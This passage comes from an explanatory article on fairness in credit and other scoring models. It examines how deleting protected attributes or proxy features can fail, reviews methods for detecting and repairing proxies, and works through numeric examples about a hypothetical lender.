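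They also used the Swiss records to imitate a profiling model designed for Austria's public employment service. The Austrian model counted being a woman against a job seeker, and put 5% of women and 3% of men in a high-risk group that would not be offered costly job training. In the imitation, boosted trees that used gender put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in that group. Without gender, they put 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men there, and ranked people by risk almost as well (AUC 0.697, down from 0.700).

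This is good evidence that a developer should at least try the model without the attribute. It is weaker support for a guarantee, because the reductions varied widely, most of the gap sometimes remained, and all the data were tabular. Höltgen and Oliver did not compare deletion with methods designed to reduce the gap, and they say that leaving out the protected attribute is not enough to ensure fairness. They also warn against excluding protected attributes by default, since using them may do more good than harm in some health settings.

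In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) instead recommend starting with all potentially relevant variables, including sensitive ones. They argue that excluding variables can hide patterns in minority groups and make a model's fairness harder to assess. They are right about assessment, but a lender can keep the group column for testing and still leave it out of the model. Whether including the attribute makes decisions fairer depends on the data, and in Höltgen and Oliver's experiments, including it generally did not.

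### When the recorded outcomes are biased

So far the lender has assumed that its repayment records are accurate. Label bias is a separate problem, because deleting a feature does not change the outcomes the model learns to predict.

In a well-known example from American health care, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on an algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Deleting race could not have fixed this, because the algorithm already didn't use it, so the developer had to choose a better label than cost.

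The same thing can happen to the lender. Suppose the 14-point weight on group B comes entirely from the staff's harsher recording of that group's late payments. In truth, 62% of borrowers in North and 52% in South repay, whichever group they belong to. These are the results of two policies, judged first by the records and then by what really happened:

| Policy | Correct according to the records | Correct in truth |
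|---|---|---|
| Approve North, refuse South | 59.2% | 55% |
| Approve everyone | 50% | 57% |

Retraining produces the first policy. Among borrowers who would repay, it refuses 2,080 from group B and 520 from group A. This policy would look like the better one if tested against the lender's own records, because they contain the same error as the training data.

Masking would only partly help. It would recover the true weight on South, −0.10, because the staff's bias lowers group B by the same 14 points in both areas. But the lender would then choose the constant by checking accuracy against the biased records, and would refuse South again. If the staff had been harsher on group B in South than in North, the weight would be wrong as well.

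Ceccon and colleagues measured the combined effect of label bias and proxies. They used seven data sets, including two of medical images, and models that never received the protected attribute. In the training data, they switched a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as high income, to unfavourable, and they left the test data unaltered. The gap in this table is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions among people whose true outcome was favourable. The AUC shows how well the other features together predicted the protected attribute.

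| Data set and attribute | AUC for the attribute | Gap, no labels switched | Gap, 20% switched | Gap, all switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The false labels lowered predictions mainly for the disadvantaged group when the other features revealed the attribute. When those features revealed little about it, predictions for the advantaged group also fell, so the gap between the groups changed much less. Ceccon and colleagues then removed the strongest proxies one at a time from the income and employment data, and label bias had less effect on the gap as the remaining proxies became weaker.

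This qualifies the common claim that a model retrained on biased outcomes will reproduce them whatever features the developer removes. Removing features cannot correct false labels, and a model trained on them will still make wrong predictions. But if the remaining features are only weakly related to group membership, the errors fall more evenly on both groups. The models in these experiments never had the protected attribute as an input, so deleting it alone does not give this protection.

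### Removing a feature without retraining

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a feature's influence from an existing model, which is called feature unlearning. The simplest method is to set the feature's weight to zero. *Unlearning to Protect* (2026) does this in the first layer of a neural network used for the security of internet-connected devices. In the lender's regression, setting the weight to zero would leave 0.62 − 0.10 × (South), which is the masked model before anyone adjusts the constant.

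More elaborate methods try to reproduce the result of retraining. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) estimates how the trained model's weights would have differed if the feature had been missing or altered in the training data, then applies that change directly. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023), the method has theoretical guarantees for simpler models, based on an earlier idea called certified removal, which limits how much the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one.

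The word "certified" could mislead a regulator, because it means only that the model is close to one retrained without the attribute. That closeness is useful only if the retrained model is acceptable. For the lender, perfect unlearning would move the weight on South from −0.10 to −0.184, reproducing the omitted variable bias. It would also preserve any bias in the repayment records.

Unlearning can also require adding something to a model. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) studies deleting training records instead of columns, and shows that removing even a very small group of records can cause a retrained model to rely on a feature that the original model never learned. An unlearning method must then add that feature to match the retrained model. The lender's regression is a mild case of this, since matching the retrained model means putting more weight on postcode.

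Some researchers use feature unlearning specifically to reduce discrimination. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) presents a method for data about networks of linked people or items. The method selects features that correlate with the sensitive attribute, sets their values to zero and updates the model. As with ordinary retraining, the benefit depends on which features the developer chooses.

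*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses the term "feature unlearning" differently, to mean removing a sensitive attribute's information from a model's predictions or internal representations. That goes beyond matching a retrained model, because the lender's retrained predictions still contain information about group membership. Anyone who knows that an applicant scored 0.408 can infer that the applicant lives in South and has an 80% chance of belonging to group B.

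## Finding proxies and removing them

The lender's third and fourth steps are to list the features correlated with group membership and to delete or alter them. This requires a measure of how much a feature reveals about group membership, and a cut-off above which the feature counts as a proxy. Lenders often improvise both. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites a survey of fair-lending practitioners, some of whom keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. The survey also records a complaint that regulators offer "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on where to draw the lines.

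### Common measures of association

The simplest measure is correlation, which shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. If the lender codes North and group A as 0, and South and group B as 1, the correlation between postcode and group is 0.6. Correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. For example, if group B were concentrated among people with middling incomes, income could be a good predictor of group and still have a correlation with it near zero.

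Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the group. Half of the lender's borrowers belong to each group, so a borrower's group has one bit of uncertainty, like a fair coin toss. Knowing the postcode leaves 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Mutual information can detect relationships of any shape, but it averages over everybody, so a feature value that reveals the group of only a few people hardly affects it.

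A third approach is to train a model to guess the protected attribute and measure how well it does. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed this in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), using the balanced error rate, which is one minus balanced accuracy. For postcode, this rate is 0.2. They guess the attribute from all the remaining features at once, so their test can also detect joint proxies. If the error rate is high enough, they conclude that no classifier trained on those features can have a disparate impact. They define disparate impact by the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable outcomes, with 0.8 as the legal threshold. But the test only shows whether the data set as a whole passes, so a lender whose data fails still has to work out which features to remove.

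Like the parity gap, all these measures depend on the population. Tschantz imagines a hiring model that is sold worldwide but has most of its users in Atlanta. One of its features might have no correlation with race in the world as a whole, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Whether the feature is a proxy then depends on which population the auditor chooses.

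A feature can also be strongly associated with a protected attribute without being a proxy for it. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant, which is associated with race. A model that predicts sickle cell anaemia uses the test for its information about the disease, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race.

### A test for revealing values

Sharma's paper, from November 2026, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing part of a feature instead of averaging over all of it. The test divides the feature's values into regions, such as the lowest tenth of incomes, the next tenth and so on. It then finds the share of people in each region who belong to the group in question. The feature counts as a proxy if the share in any region is at least

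> T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the whole population. B is the strength of evidence that the organisation requires, measured as how many times more common the region must be among group members than among other people. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, since the odds of membership inside the region equal B times the odds in the population.

Suppose the group makes up 20% of the population, so π = 0.2, and the organisation sets B at 19. The odds of membership in the population are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 4.75, which is a probability of 4.75/5.75 = 0.826. The test therefore flags a feature if at least 82.6% of the people in some region belong to the group.

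Fixing the strength of evidence B and letting the cut-off T vary means that flagging a proxy requires equally strong evidence for groups of every size. A fixed cut-off would be simpler, but it would make proxies for small groups much harder to flag. If the cut-off were 95% for every group, flagging a proxy would require evidence of strength 19 for a group with half the population and about 614 for a group with 3%.

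The organisation also has to choose the size of the regions. The share is π if there is a single region, and some region always has a share of 100% if each contains one person. Small regions catch small pockets of group members but produce more false alarms, because the test takes the highest share and some shares will be high by chance. Sharma therefore recommends using a cautious lower estimate of each share.

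To compare the test with older measures, Sharma generated 10,000 artificial records with π = 0.2. In one feature, the likelihood of group membership rose smoothly with the feature's value. Another had a "local pocket" near the middle of its range, which contained a tenth of the population, nearly all of them group members. A third had a value held by only 1% of people, nearly all of whom belonged to the group.

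| Artificial feature | Test statistic (highest share) | Mutual information | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise, weak | 0.31 | 0.014 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Smooth rise, strong | 0.95 | 0.315 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Local pocket, strong | 0.91 | 0.147 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rare value, strong | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Almost any screen that used correlation or AUC would miss the local pocket, even though it contained nearly half of the group's members and very few other people. A lender that refused everyone in the pocket and no one else would have a parity gap of about 0.48. Mutual information detected the pocket, but the rare value scored the same as a smooth feature that revealed very little about group membership.

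The comparison is a little unfair to the guessing approach because Sharma computed the AUC for the pocket by ranking people on the feature's raw value. A decision tree trained to guess the group would probably have found the pocket. The new test can also miss pockets near its threshold. When Sharma built one with a true share of exactly 0.826, the test statistic was 0.78 and the feature passed.

On the Adult income records, with B at 19, the test flagged the value "husband" as a proxy for male, "wife" as a proxy for female, and several countries of birth as proxies for race. Mutual information ranked these countries badly. It gave "born in the United States" a higher score for Asian-Pacific Islander than "born in China", although only 1% of the people born in the United States belonged to that group, compared with 97.5% of those born in China.

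### What passing the test leaves open

The lender's postcode passes this test at B = 19. Each group makes up half of the borrowers, so T is 0.95. Only 80% of borrowers in South belong to group B, so the evidence in postcode has a strength of 4. Postcode would still pass even if 94% of group B lived in South and 94% of group A lived in North, and a model that approved borrowers in North and refused those in South would then have a parity gap of 0.88.

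A feature can also fail the test even though it could produce only a small gap between groups. The rare value in Sharma's experiment fails, but so few people have it that a model using nothing else could not have a parity gap above about 0.05. The test is meant to find features that could support disparate treatment of some people, and it does not limit the gap between groups. A lender could set B much lower than 19, but Sharma leaves that choice to each organisation and suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points.

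### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Deleting a flagged feature also deletes whatever it says about repayment. Sharma's alternative is to alter each person's value by an amount calculated from their other features:

> adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features).

A training algorithm chooses the function g to make the most revealing region less revealing, with a penalty for large changes. It needs data on who belongs to the group during training, but not when the finished model is in use.

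Sharma tried this on 2018 California census records, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The group was people recorded as "some other race alone", about 12% of the population. They made up a large enough share of people without a high-school diploma to make education a proxy at B = 3, where T is 0.28. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The next table compares deletion with one setting of the adjustment and with adding random noise to the feature.

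| Version of the education feature | Test statistic | AUC compared with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | +0.0102 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 0.161 | +0.0079 |
| Random noise added | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
| Deleted | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjusted feature kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost, and it passed the test comfortably. In experiments on artificial data, adjusted proxies that were strong predictors kept 68% to 90% of their benefit.

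However, the model that uses the adjusted feature also receives the other features, and g is a fixed function of them. Anyone who knows g can subtract the adjustment and recover the original value exactly, and a flexible enough model could learn to do the same. The full record therefore contains as much information about group membership as before, and the largest parity gap that a malicious user could produce is unchanged.

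Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in an alternative to deletion. The paper discloses this. It also acknowledges that the test evaluates one feature at a time, so features that pass individually could still reveal the group when combined.

### Looking for proxies inside the model

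The measures so far describe the data, but Datta and colleagues look inside the trained model. They define a model as using a proxy if some part of it is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and influential on the final decision.

Another of their banks shows why the decisions alone may not reveal this. It offers loans to people in mostly white zip codes. To hide the pattern, it also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. Its offers now have no association with race, so a regulator who measured the parity gap would find none. But the model still contains a step that sorts people by the racial make-up of their zip code, and the decision depends on that step.

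To measure association, Datta and colleagues use a version of mutual information that runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if the part of the model and the attribute each predict the other. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals its user's sex but is a weak proxy on this measure, because knowing someone's sex isn't enough to work out their locker number. The locker room is a perfect proxy, because it and the user's sex can each be inferred from the other. Datta and colleagues require prediction in both directions because a model's inputs together reveal the attribute so often that most models would fail a one-way test.

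A part's influence is the chance that a decision changes when you replace one person's result for that part with another random person's. Suppose the lender approves applicants who live in North and refuses those who live in South. The step that checks whether an applicant lives in South has an association of 0.16 with group. Its influence is 0.5 because half of all random swaps would change the decision.

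The detection algorithm computes both numbers for every expression in the model's program and reports those that exceed the chosen thresholds. A person then decides which of the reported uses are acceptable. Datta and colleagues call this role the "normative judgment oracle" and do not try to automate it. For instance, they trained a decision tree on Japanese credit records without gender, and its first split was on whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness was more closely associated with gender than the tree's final decisions were, but they note that a lender might justify using it as a business necessity.

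For each unacceptable use, the repair algorithm replaces an expression in or near the part of the model responsible with a constant. It chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy least while bringing association or influence below the threshold. The algorithm does not retrain the model, so no other feature gains weight the way postcode did in the lender's regression.

The repair can reduce a proxy's influence without removing the question that uses it. Datta and colleagues trained another decision tree on the Adult records, again without gender, and treated a prediction of high income as a loan approval. The tree's first question was about relationship status, which largely reveals gender through the values "husband" and "wife". The repair algorithm kept that question and replaced a later question about education, which made the answer to the first one matter much less.

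Datta and colleagues prove that detection reports every expression above the thresholds and no others. They also prove that repair always finishes and leaves the model with no above-threshold use that the human judge rejected. These guarantees apply to a specific model, and an inspector with full access to it could repeat the check.

They are also narrower than they may sound. Datta and colleagues show that no definition of proxy use can meet four reasonable requirements if it considers only which inputs lead to which decisions:

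- a model that depends on the protected attribute as an input has proxy use;
- replacing that input with a perfect prediction of it from other inputs does not change the verdict;
- adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict either;
- a model whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute has no proxy use.

A proxy's effects can cancel out inside a program, so comparing only its inputs and decisions can miss the proxy. Datta and colleagues therefore use a definition that depends on how the program is written, so two models that make identical decisions can receive different verdicts. A developer could hide a proxy by rewriting the program until no single expression exceeded the thresholds. Datta and colleagues assume that the developer cooperates, which is a large assumption if the guarantee is meant to convince outsiders. Their algorithm can also miss a proxy made up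 of many separate expressions, each with little influence, and it is impractical for large neural networks.

### The version for linear regression

Linear regression allows a more thorough search. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines a component of a regression as any sum that takes between 0% and 100% of each of its terms. A component might include all of the postcode term and half of the income term. A component's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

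The model has infinitely many components, so the algorithm cannot list them. Instead it searches for the most influential component whose association is at least some threshold. An exact solution shows whether the model contains a proxy, but it can be hard to compute. Yeom and colleagues also give a fast approximation that overestimates influence. It can therefore raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing, the model contains no proxy above the thresholds.

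A search that finds no proxies also limits the gap between the groups' average predictions, because the whole model counts as one of its own components. Suppose the search finds no component, including the whole model, with an association of 0.04 or more. The correlation between the predictions and group membership must then be below 0.2. If the two groups are equal in size, their average predictions differ by less than 0.4 standard deviations. This does not directly limit the gap in approval rates, which depends on where the lender sets its cut-off.

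Yeom and colleagues applied the search to a model that Chicago's police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They could not obtain the model, so they fitted their own regression to its published scores for 290,085 people. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in those scores. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.02, the most influential had a variance equal to 23% of the variance of the predictions. When they raised the threshold to 0.04, the figure fell to about 4%. They took this as consistent with the model creator's claim to have avoided variables that could lead to discrimination.

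The method also lets the user exempt one feature whose use seems justified. Exempting gang membership left no component with an association of 0.033 or more, which means that much of the proxy use came from that feature. But the search cannot determine whether gang membership is a fair basis for the score, so someone has to decide that before treating the lower figure as evidence that the model is fair.

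### Removal guided by a causal graph

Kilbertus and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, to work out when deleting a proxy is enough. Someone first labels certain effects of the protected attribute as proxies. A model then has no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value, and updating everything the proxy affects, would not change the distribution of the model's predictions.

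If the proxy has no effect on the remaining features, deleting it meets this standard. But suppose South has few bank branches, and living there shortens a person's credit history by two years. A model without postcode still uses credit history, so it still penalises people for living in South. The lender can correct this by adding two years to the credit history of everyone who lives there. In symbols, if P is the proxy, X is a feature and β is the effect of P on X, the model should use X − βP. The lender has to keep postcode as an input to make this correction.

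The hard part is finding β. Suppose group B borrowers have credit histories five years shorter than group A borrowers in the same area. Group B makes up 80% of South and 20% of North, so the average difference between the areas is

> 2 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 5 years.

A lender that simply compared the areas would add five years instead of two. Comparing borrowers within each group would give the right answer here, but only because the example has no other common causes. If family wealth affects both where people live and when they first borrow, the comparison within groups is also wrong. The lender would have to know about these effects and include family wealth in the graph.

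So the guarantee depends on a causal graph that researchers usually cannot confirm from the data. Kilbertus and colleagues say that their framework assumes a valid graph, and their paper has no experiments. Even with a perfect graph, the guarantee covers only the influence that passes through the labelled proxies. After the correct adjustment, group B borrowers still have credit histories five years shorter, and the model can use that difference.

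A stricter version of the framework allows the protected attribute to have an influence only through features that someone has accepted as legitimate. To meet this standard and keep the legitimate influence, a model generally has to take the protected attribute as an input, which fairness through unawareness forbids.

Tschantz objects that a proxy need not be an effect of the attribute. An employer that wanted to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could ask applicants whether they were willing to gather shopping carts. Good health explains both low healthcare costs and willingness to do this work, so the question would serve as a proxy even though neither causes the other.

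### When nobody recorded the attribute

In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) use a four-step method to try to select features and train a fair model when the records lack the protected attribute.

1. **Choose related features.** For the Adult records, where the hidden attribute is gender, these are age, relationship status and marital status.
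2. **Estimate the attribute.** A statistical procedure divides people into clusters with similar values of those features, and gives each person a probability of belonging to each cluster.
3. **Subtract what the clusters predict.** The method predicts every feature from these probabilities and keeps only the part left over.
4. **Train the model.** Training penalises predictions that vary with the estimated attribute. If there are many features, a selection procedure first picks a small set of useful ones.

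The estimates were weak, with an AUC of 0.70 for gender in the Adult records, 0.62 for race in the COMPAS records on reoffending, and 0.57 for gender in a set of heart records. Even so, the method did better on the Adult records than removing the related features outright. In this table, the gap is the largest difference between the groups' true positive or false positive rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
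|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 0.046 |
| Related features removed | 80.1% | 0.124 |
| Lin and Booth's method | 83.7% | 0.025 |

Removing the related features lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points and nearly tripled the equalised-odds gap. It also reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.089 to 0.071, so a lender that checked only demographic parity would have considered the removal a modest success.

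The method assumes that the clusters match the protected attribute. Lin and Booth show that the data sometimes cannot identify the clusters even in principle. With a single yes-or-no feature, the procedure must estimate three unknown numbers from one observed number. Identifying two hidden groups requires at least three such features, and even three may not be enough. The procedure also does not ensure that the clusters it finds are men and women rather than, say, married and unmarried people.

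Selecting features can also introduce a proxy. In one simulation, a feature was strongly linked to the hidden group but had no effect on the outcome. The selection procedure still chose it in about half of ten runs.

American lenders more often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and Sharma shows how this weakens a screen. Suppose the estimate gives every group member a 90% probability of membership and everyone else 10%, and the group is half the population. A region where 95% of people belong to the group will then appear to have a share of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. At B = 19 the threshold is 0.95, so the test would miss this region. The lender can lower the threshold to 0.86, but only if it has measured the estimate's accuracy on people whose race it knows.

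This correction assumes that the estimate's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. The assumption fails for postcode, the feature the lender has most reason to check, if the lender used addresses to estimate race. The lender would then be checking postcode against an estimate based partly on postcode.

Every screen needs a list of candidates, as well as the protected attribute or an estimate of it. For Sharma the candidates are single columns, for Datta and colleagues they are expressions in a program, and for Kilbertus and colleagues they are variables that someone has drawn in a graph and labelled as proxies. If a screen finds no proxies, that result applies only to the candidates on its list.

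## Why removing features one at a time can fail

A lender could check every column in its data, find that none of them reveals group membership on its own, and still be able to work out each applicant's group by combining columns. A test of one column at a time will miss this kind of joint proxy, which Sharma calls a "complex" proxy.

### Two features that are safe apart

Suppose each applicant's record contains the results of two independent tosses of a fair coin. Applicants whose two results match belong to group A, and the rest belong to group B.

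| First coin | Second coin | Share of applicants | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 25% | A |
| Tails | Tails | 25% | A |
| Heads | Tails | 25% | B |
| Tails | Heads | 25% | B |

For each coin, half of group A and half of group B have heads, so neither coin alone gives any information about group. Each coin's correlation and mutual information with group are zero, and the best guess from either coin alone has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Any screen that checks one feature at a time therefore passes both coins. But anyone who sees both coins knows the applicant's group for certain. The largest possible parity gap, which is twice the best balanced accuracy minus one, is 0 with either coin alone and 1 with both.

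Ordinary features can behave in a similar way. Suppose a town has two postcodes, North and South, and half of each group lives in each postcode. In group A, 90% of people in North and 10% in South live in houses, and the rest live in flats. In group B, these percentages are reversed. Half of each group lives in a house, so neither postcode nor type of home predicts a person's group by itself. A model that uses both can predict the group with a balanced accuracy of 0.9 and can have a parity gap of 0.8.

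A lender could unintentionally create a large gap in approval rates here. Suppose it gives one point for living in North and one for living in a house, and approves only applicants with two points because they have the best repayment records. It would approve 45% of group A and 5% of group B. Both groups average one point, so a regulator who compared average scores would find no difference.

### Many weak proxies

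Real data rarely contain a pattern as neat as the coins. More often, the problem is that many features each reveal a little, as in the browsing histories that Ceccon and colleagues mention.

Suppose the lender has 100 features. Within each group, the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Group B's average on each feature is 0.2 higher than group A's. If the groups are equal in size, each feature has a correlation of about 0.1 with group membership. Among the tenth of applicants with the highest values of any one feature, about 59% belong to group B. Sharma's test, at the strictness used earlier, would flag the feature only if that share reached 95%.

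Now add up each applicant's 100 values. The groups' average totals differ by 100 × 0.2 = 20. The standard deviation of the total within each group is only √100 = 10, because independent variations partly cancel out. The groups were 0.2 standard deviations apart on each feature, and they are two standard deviations apart on the total. Guess "group B" for anyone whose total is above the midpoint, and the guess is right for 84% of each group. In general, with d features whose averages differ by δ standard deviations,

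> best balanced accuracy = Φ(δ√d / 2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average.

| Features kept | Best balanced accuracy | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Deleting half of the 100 features lowers the largest gap only from 0.68 to 0.52. The lender would have to delete 99 of them to get the gap below 0.1. Ranking the features by correlation would not help the lender choose which to delete, because they all have the same correlation.

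An ordinary model can reach these limits. Suppose belonging to group B lowers the repayment rate by 14 percentage points, as in the lender's first regression, and the 100 features are related to repayment only through group membership. If the lender deletes the group column and retrains, the regression gives each feature a weight of about a third of a percentage point per standard deviation. Each weight is small enough to seem harmless, but together they put group B's average prediction seven points below group A's, half the original effect. If the lender then approves the half of applicants with the best scores, its parity gap is the full 0.68.

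The formula assumes that the features are independent within each group. If they overlap, the gap grows more slowly as features are added. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, 100 features would allow a gap of about 0.24, and adding more would never raise it above 0.25. This may be why, in the health records that Cheng and colleagues studied, features beyond the first 21 added little information about race. A lender cannot tell from a list of single-feature correlations how much its features overlap.

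Yeom and colleagues found such a joint proxy in data on 1,994 American communities. They removed the variables that measure race directly and trained a linear regression on the remaining 90 to predict the rate of violent crime. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The input most closely associated with this attribute had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it. A weighted combination of 58 inputs had a squared correlation of 0.85, and its variance was about a third of the variance of the model's predictions.

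A screen would have flagged some of these inputs, since 0.73 is already high. But when Yeom and colleagues exempted any one variable from their search, they still found proxies nearly as strong, because related variables could take its place. They also found a component whose variance was 14.5 times that of the whole model's predictions. The other inputs cancelled most of it out, and deleting an input can disrupt such cancellation.

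### A deletion that increased the disparity

*Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) gives a small artificial example in which removing a proxy makes matters worse. Each person has three features, each either −1 or 1. The third is unrelated to group and has only a small effect on the outcome. The first two are distributed as follows.

| First feature | Second feature | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Chance of a good outcome |
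|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 60% | 5% | Over 99% |
| −1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | n/a |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 20% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 75% | Over 99% |

In one example, a good outcome is almost certain if the first two features match and almost impossible if they differ. Both features are proxies for group membership, because their values are distributed very differently in the two groups. Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 50,000 samples and measured a disparity of 14.0%. When they deleted the first feature and trained another model, the disparity rose to 24.8%.

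The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' predicted outcomes. It is zero if the model predicts good outcomes equally often for both groups, and it grows as the two rates move apart. It is not a difference in percentage points. For example, rates of 50% and 75% would give a divergence of about 14%, and rates of 50% and 81% about 24%.

The table shows why the disparity grew. A model with both features can tell whether they match, which they do for 75% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, so the groups get similar predictions. Without the first feature, the model can still see that everyone with a 1 on the second feature has a good outcome. It cannot separate the two kinds of people who have a −1. If the groups are equal in size, 59% of the people with a −1 have good outcomes, so the model gives all of them a chance of about 59%. That describes 85% of group 0 but only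 25% of group 1. The average predicted chance is now about 65% for group 0 and 90% for group 1, and the difference has grown from five points to 25. (These shares imply a lower starting disparity than the published 14.0%, but the deletion increases it in either case.)

The effect on lending decisions depends on the lender's cut-off. Before the deletion, the parity gap was 0.05 whether the lender required a predicted chance of repaying above 50% or one of 60%. With the retrained model, the 50% cut-off leads the lender to approve everybody, which reduces the gap to 0, although many of the new borrowers are almost certain to default. Under the 60% cut-off, the lender approves 15% of group 0 and 75% of group 1, and the gap rises to 0.60.

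Deleting both proxies would close the gap but would leave only the third feature, which is almost useless for prediction. Wang and colleagues instead propose altering the recorded features of people in the disadvantaged group, which reduced the divergence in this example to 0.0%. Their method requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, so it is incompatible with fairness through unawareness.

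### Why a feature has no fixed effect on fairness

Lechner and colleagues prove that deleting a feature can increase or reduce unfairness, depending on the model's other features. They measure unfairness by equalised odds and assume a user who cares only about accuracy.

A version of their construction with loan applicants shows how this works. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay and 50 would default. One feature records whether the applicant has a landline telephone. Exactly half of the people in every combination of group and outcome have one, so a landline by itself reveals nothing about group or repayment. The lender's other features identify most of the defaulters, but they may fail to separate repayers from defaulters in one or both of these pools:

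- **Pool 1** contains 20 repayers, who all have landlines, and 10 defaulters from group A, who do not.
- **Pool 2** contains 20 repayers and 10 defaulters from group B, who all have landlines.

If the lender cannot tell who in a pool would repay, the most accurate policy is to approve everyone in it, because most would. The landline feature separates repayers from defaulters perfectly in pool 1 but doesn't help in pool 2.

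| Pools the other features cannot separate | Defaulters approved with the landline feature, A / B | Defaulters approved without it, A / B | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 only | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% | Rises from 0 to 0.1 |
| Pools 1 and 2 | 0% / 20% | 20% / 20% | Falls from 0.1 to 0 |

In the second row, deleting the feature closes the gap only by adding mistakes in group A, without correcting any in group B.

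The theorem covers almost any feature, requiring only that it leave some doubt about both group and outcome and not single out individuals. For every such feature, there is a population in which deleting it can have opposite effects on fairness, depending on which of two sets of other features accompanies it. Nobody can therefore call a feature fair or unfair by looking at that feature alone, and Lechner and colleagues conclude that the fairness of a single feature is "an ill defined notion". The theorem does not show how often real data behave this way.

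They also prove that a feature and a set of other features can each be perfectly safe alone but as unsafe as possible together. In their example of eight people, the two-coin pattern appears both among those with good outcomes and among those with bad ones. Every possible model that uses only one of the two features satisfies equalised odds, but someone using both can approve everyone in one group and refuse everyone in the other.

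The same pattern can also help fairness. In another example from the same paper, two features are each useless on their own for predicting the outcome, but together they allow a model that makes no errors and treats the groups equally. Deleting either feature would rule out that model.

These results are consistent with the earlier one that deleting a feature never helps a malicious user. That result concerns the limit, which is the largest gap among all possible models. Deleting a feature can't raise the limit because it only removes models. But an accuracy-driven user chooses the most accurate model, and if the deletion removes it, the next most accurate one may have a larger gap, up to the limit.

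Wang and colleagues' example shows both effects. Before the deletion, a malicious user could produce a parity gap of 0.60 by approving only people with a 1 on the second feature, and the largest possible gap after the deletion is still 0.60. The accuracy-driven lender's gap started at 0.05 and, with the stricter cut-off, rose to 0.60. So a lender that measures a small gap and then deletes another proxy as a precaution can no longer rely on its measurement.

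### When the deleted feature was a good predictor

A proxy may also predict the outcome well, and removing it can make group membership more useful to a model. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study rules that simplify a more complicated way of ranking applicants. Dropping a variable is one such simplification, because applicants who differ only on that variable then get the same score.

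They assume that an applicant's features determine how well the applicant would do, and that group makes no further difference. One group is disadvantaged in the sense that fewer of its members have the features that lead to good results. Suppose, for instance, that applicants succeed only if they have two qualifications, which people acquire independently:

| | Has the first | Has the second | Succeeds, among those with the first |
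|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Disadvantaged group | 10% | 20% | 20% |

A decision-maker who sees both qualifications gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If the second qualification is missing from the data, group becomes a strong predictor, because applicants with the first qualification succeed 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that group helps predict performance whenever a rule ignores it and gives the same score to applicants who would perform differently. Adding group to such a rule makes it more accurate and reduces the disadvantaged group's share of those admitted.

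After a lender deletes the group column, its training algorithm can still use any remaining proxies for group membership. If the lender then deletes a good predictor of repayment, those proxies become more useful for prediction, and retraining is likely to give them more weight.

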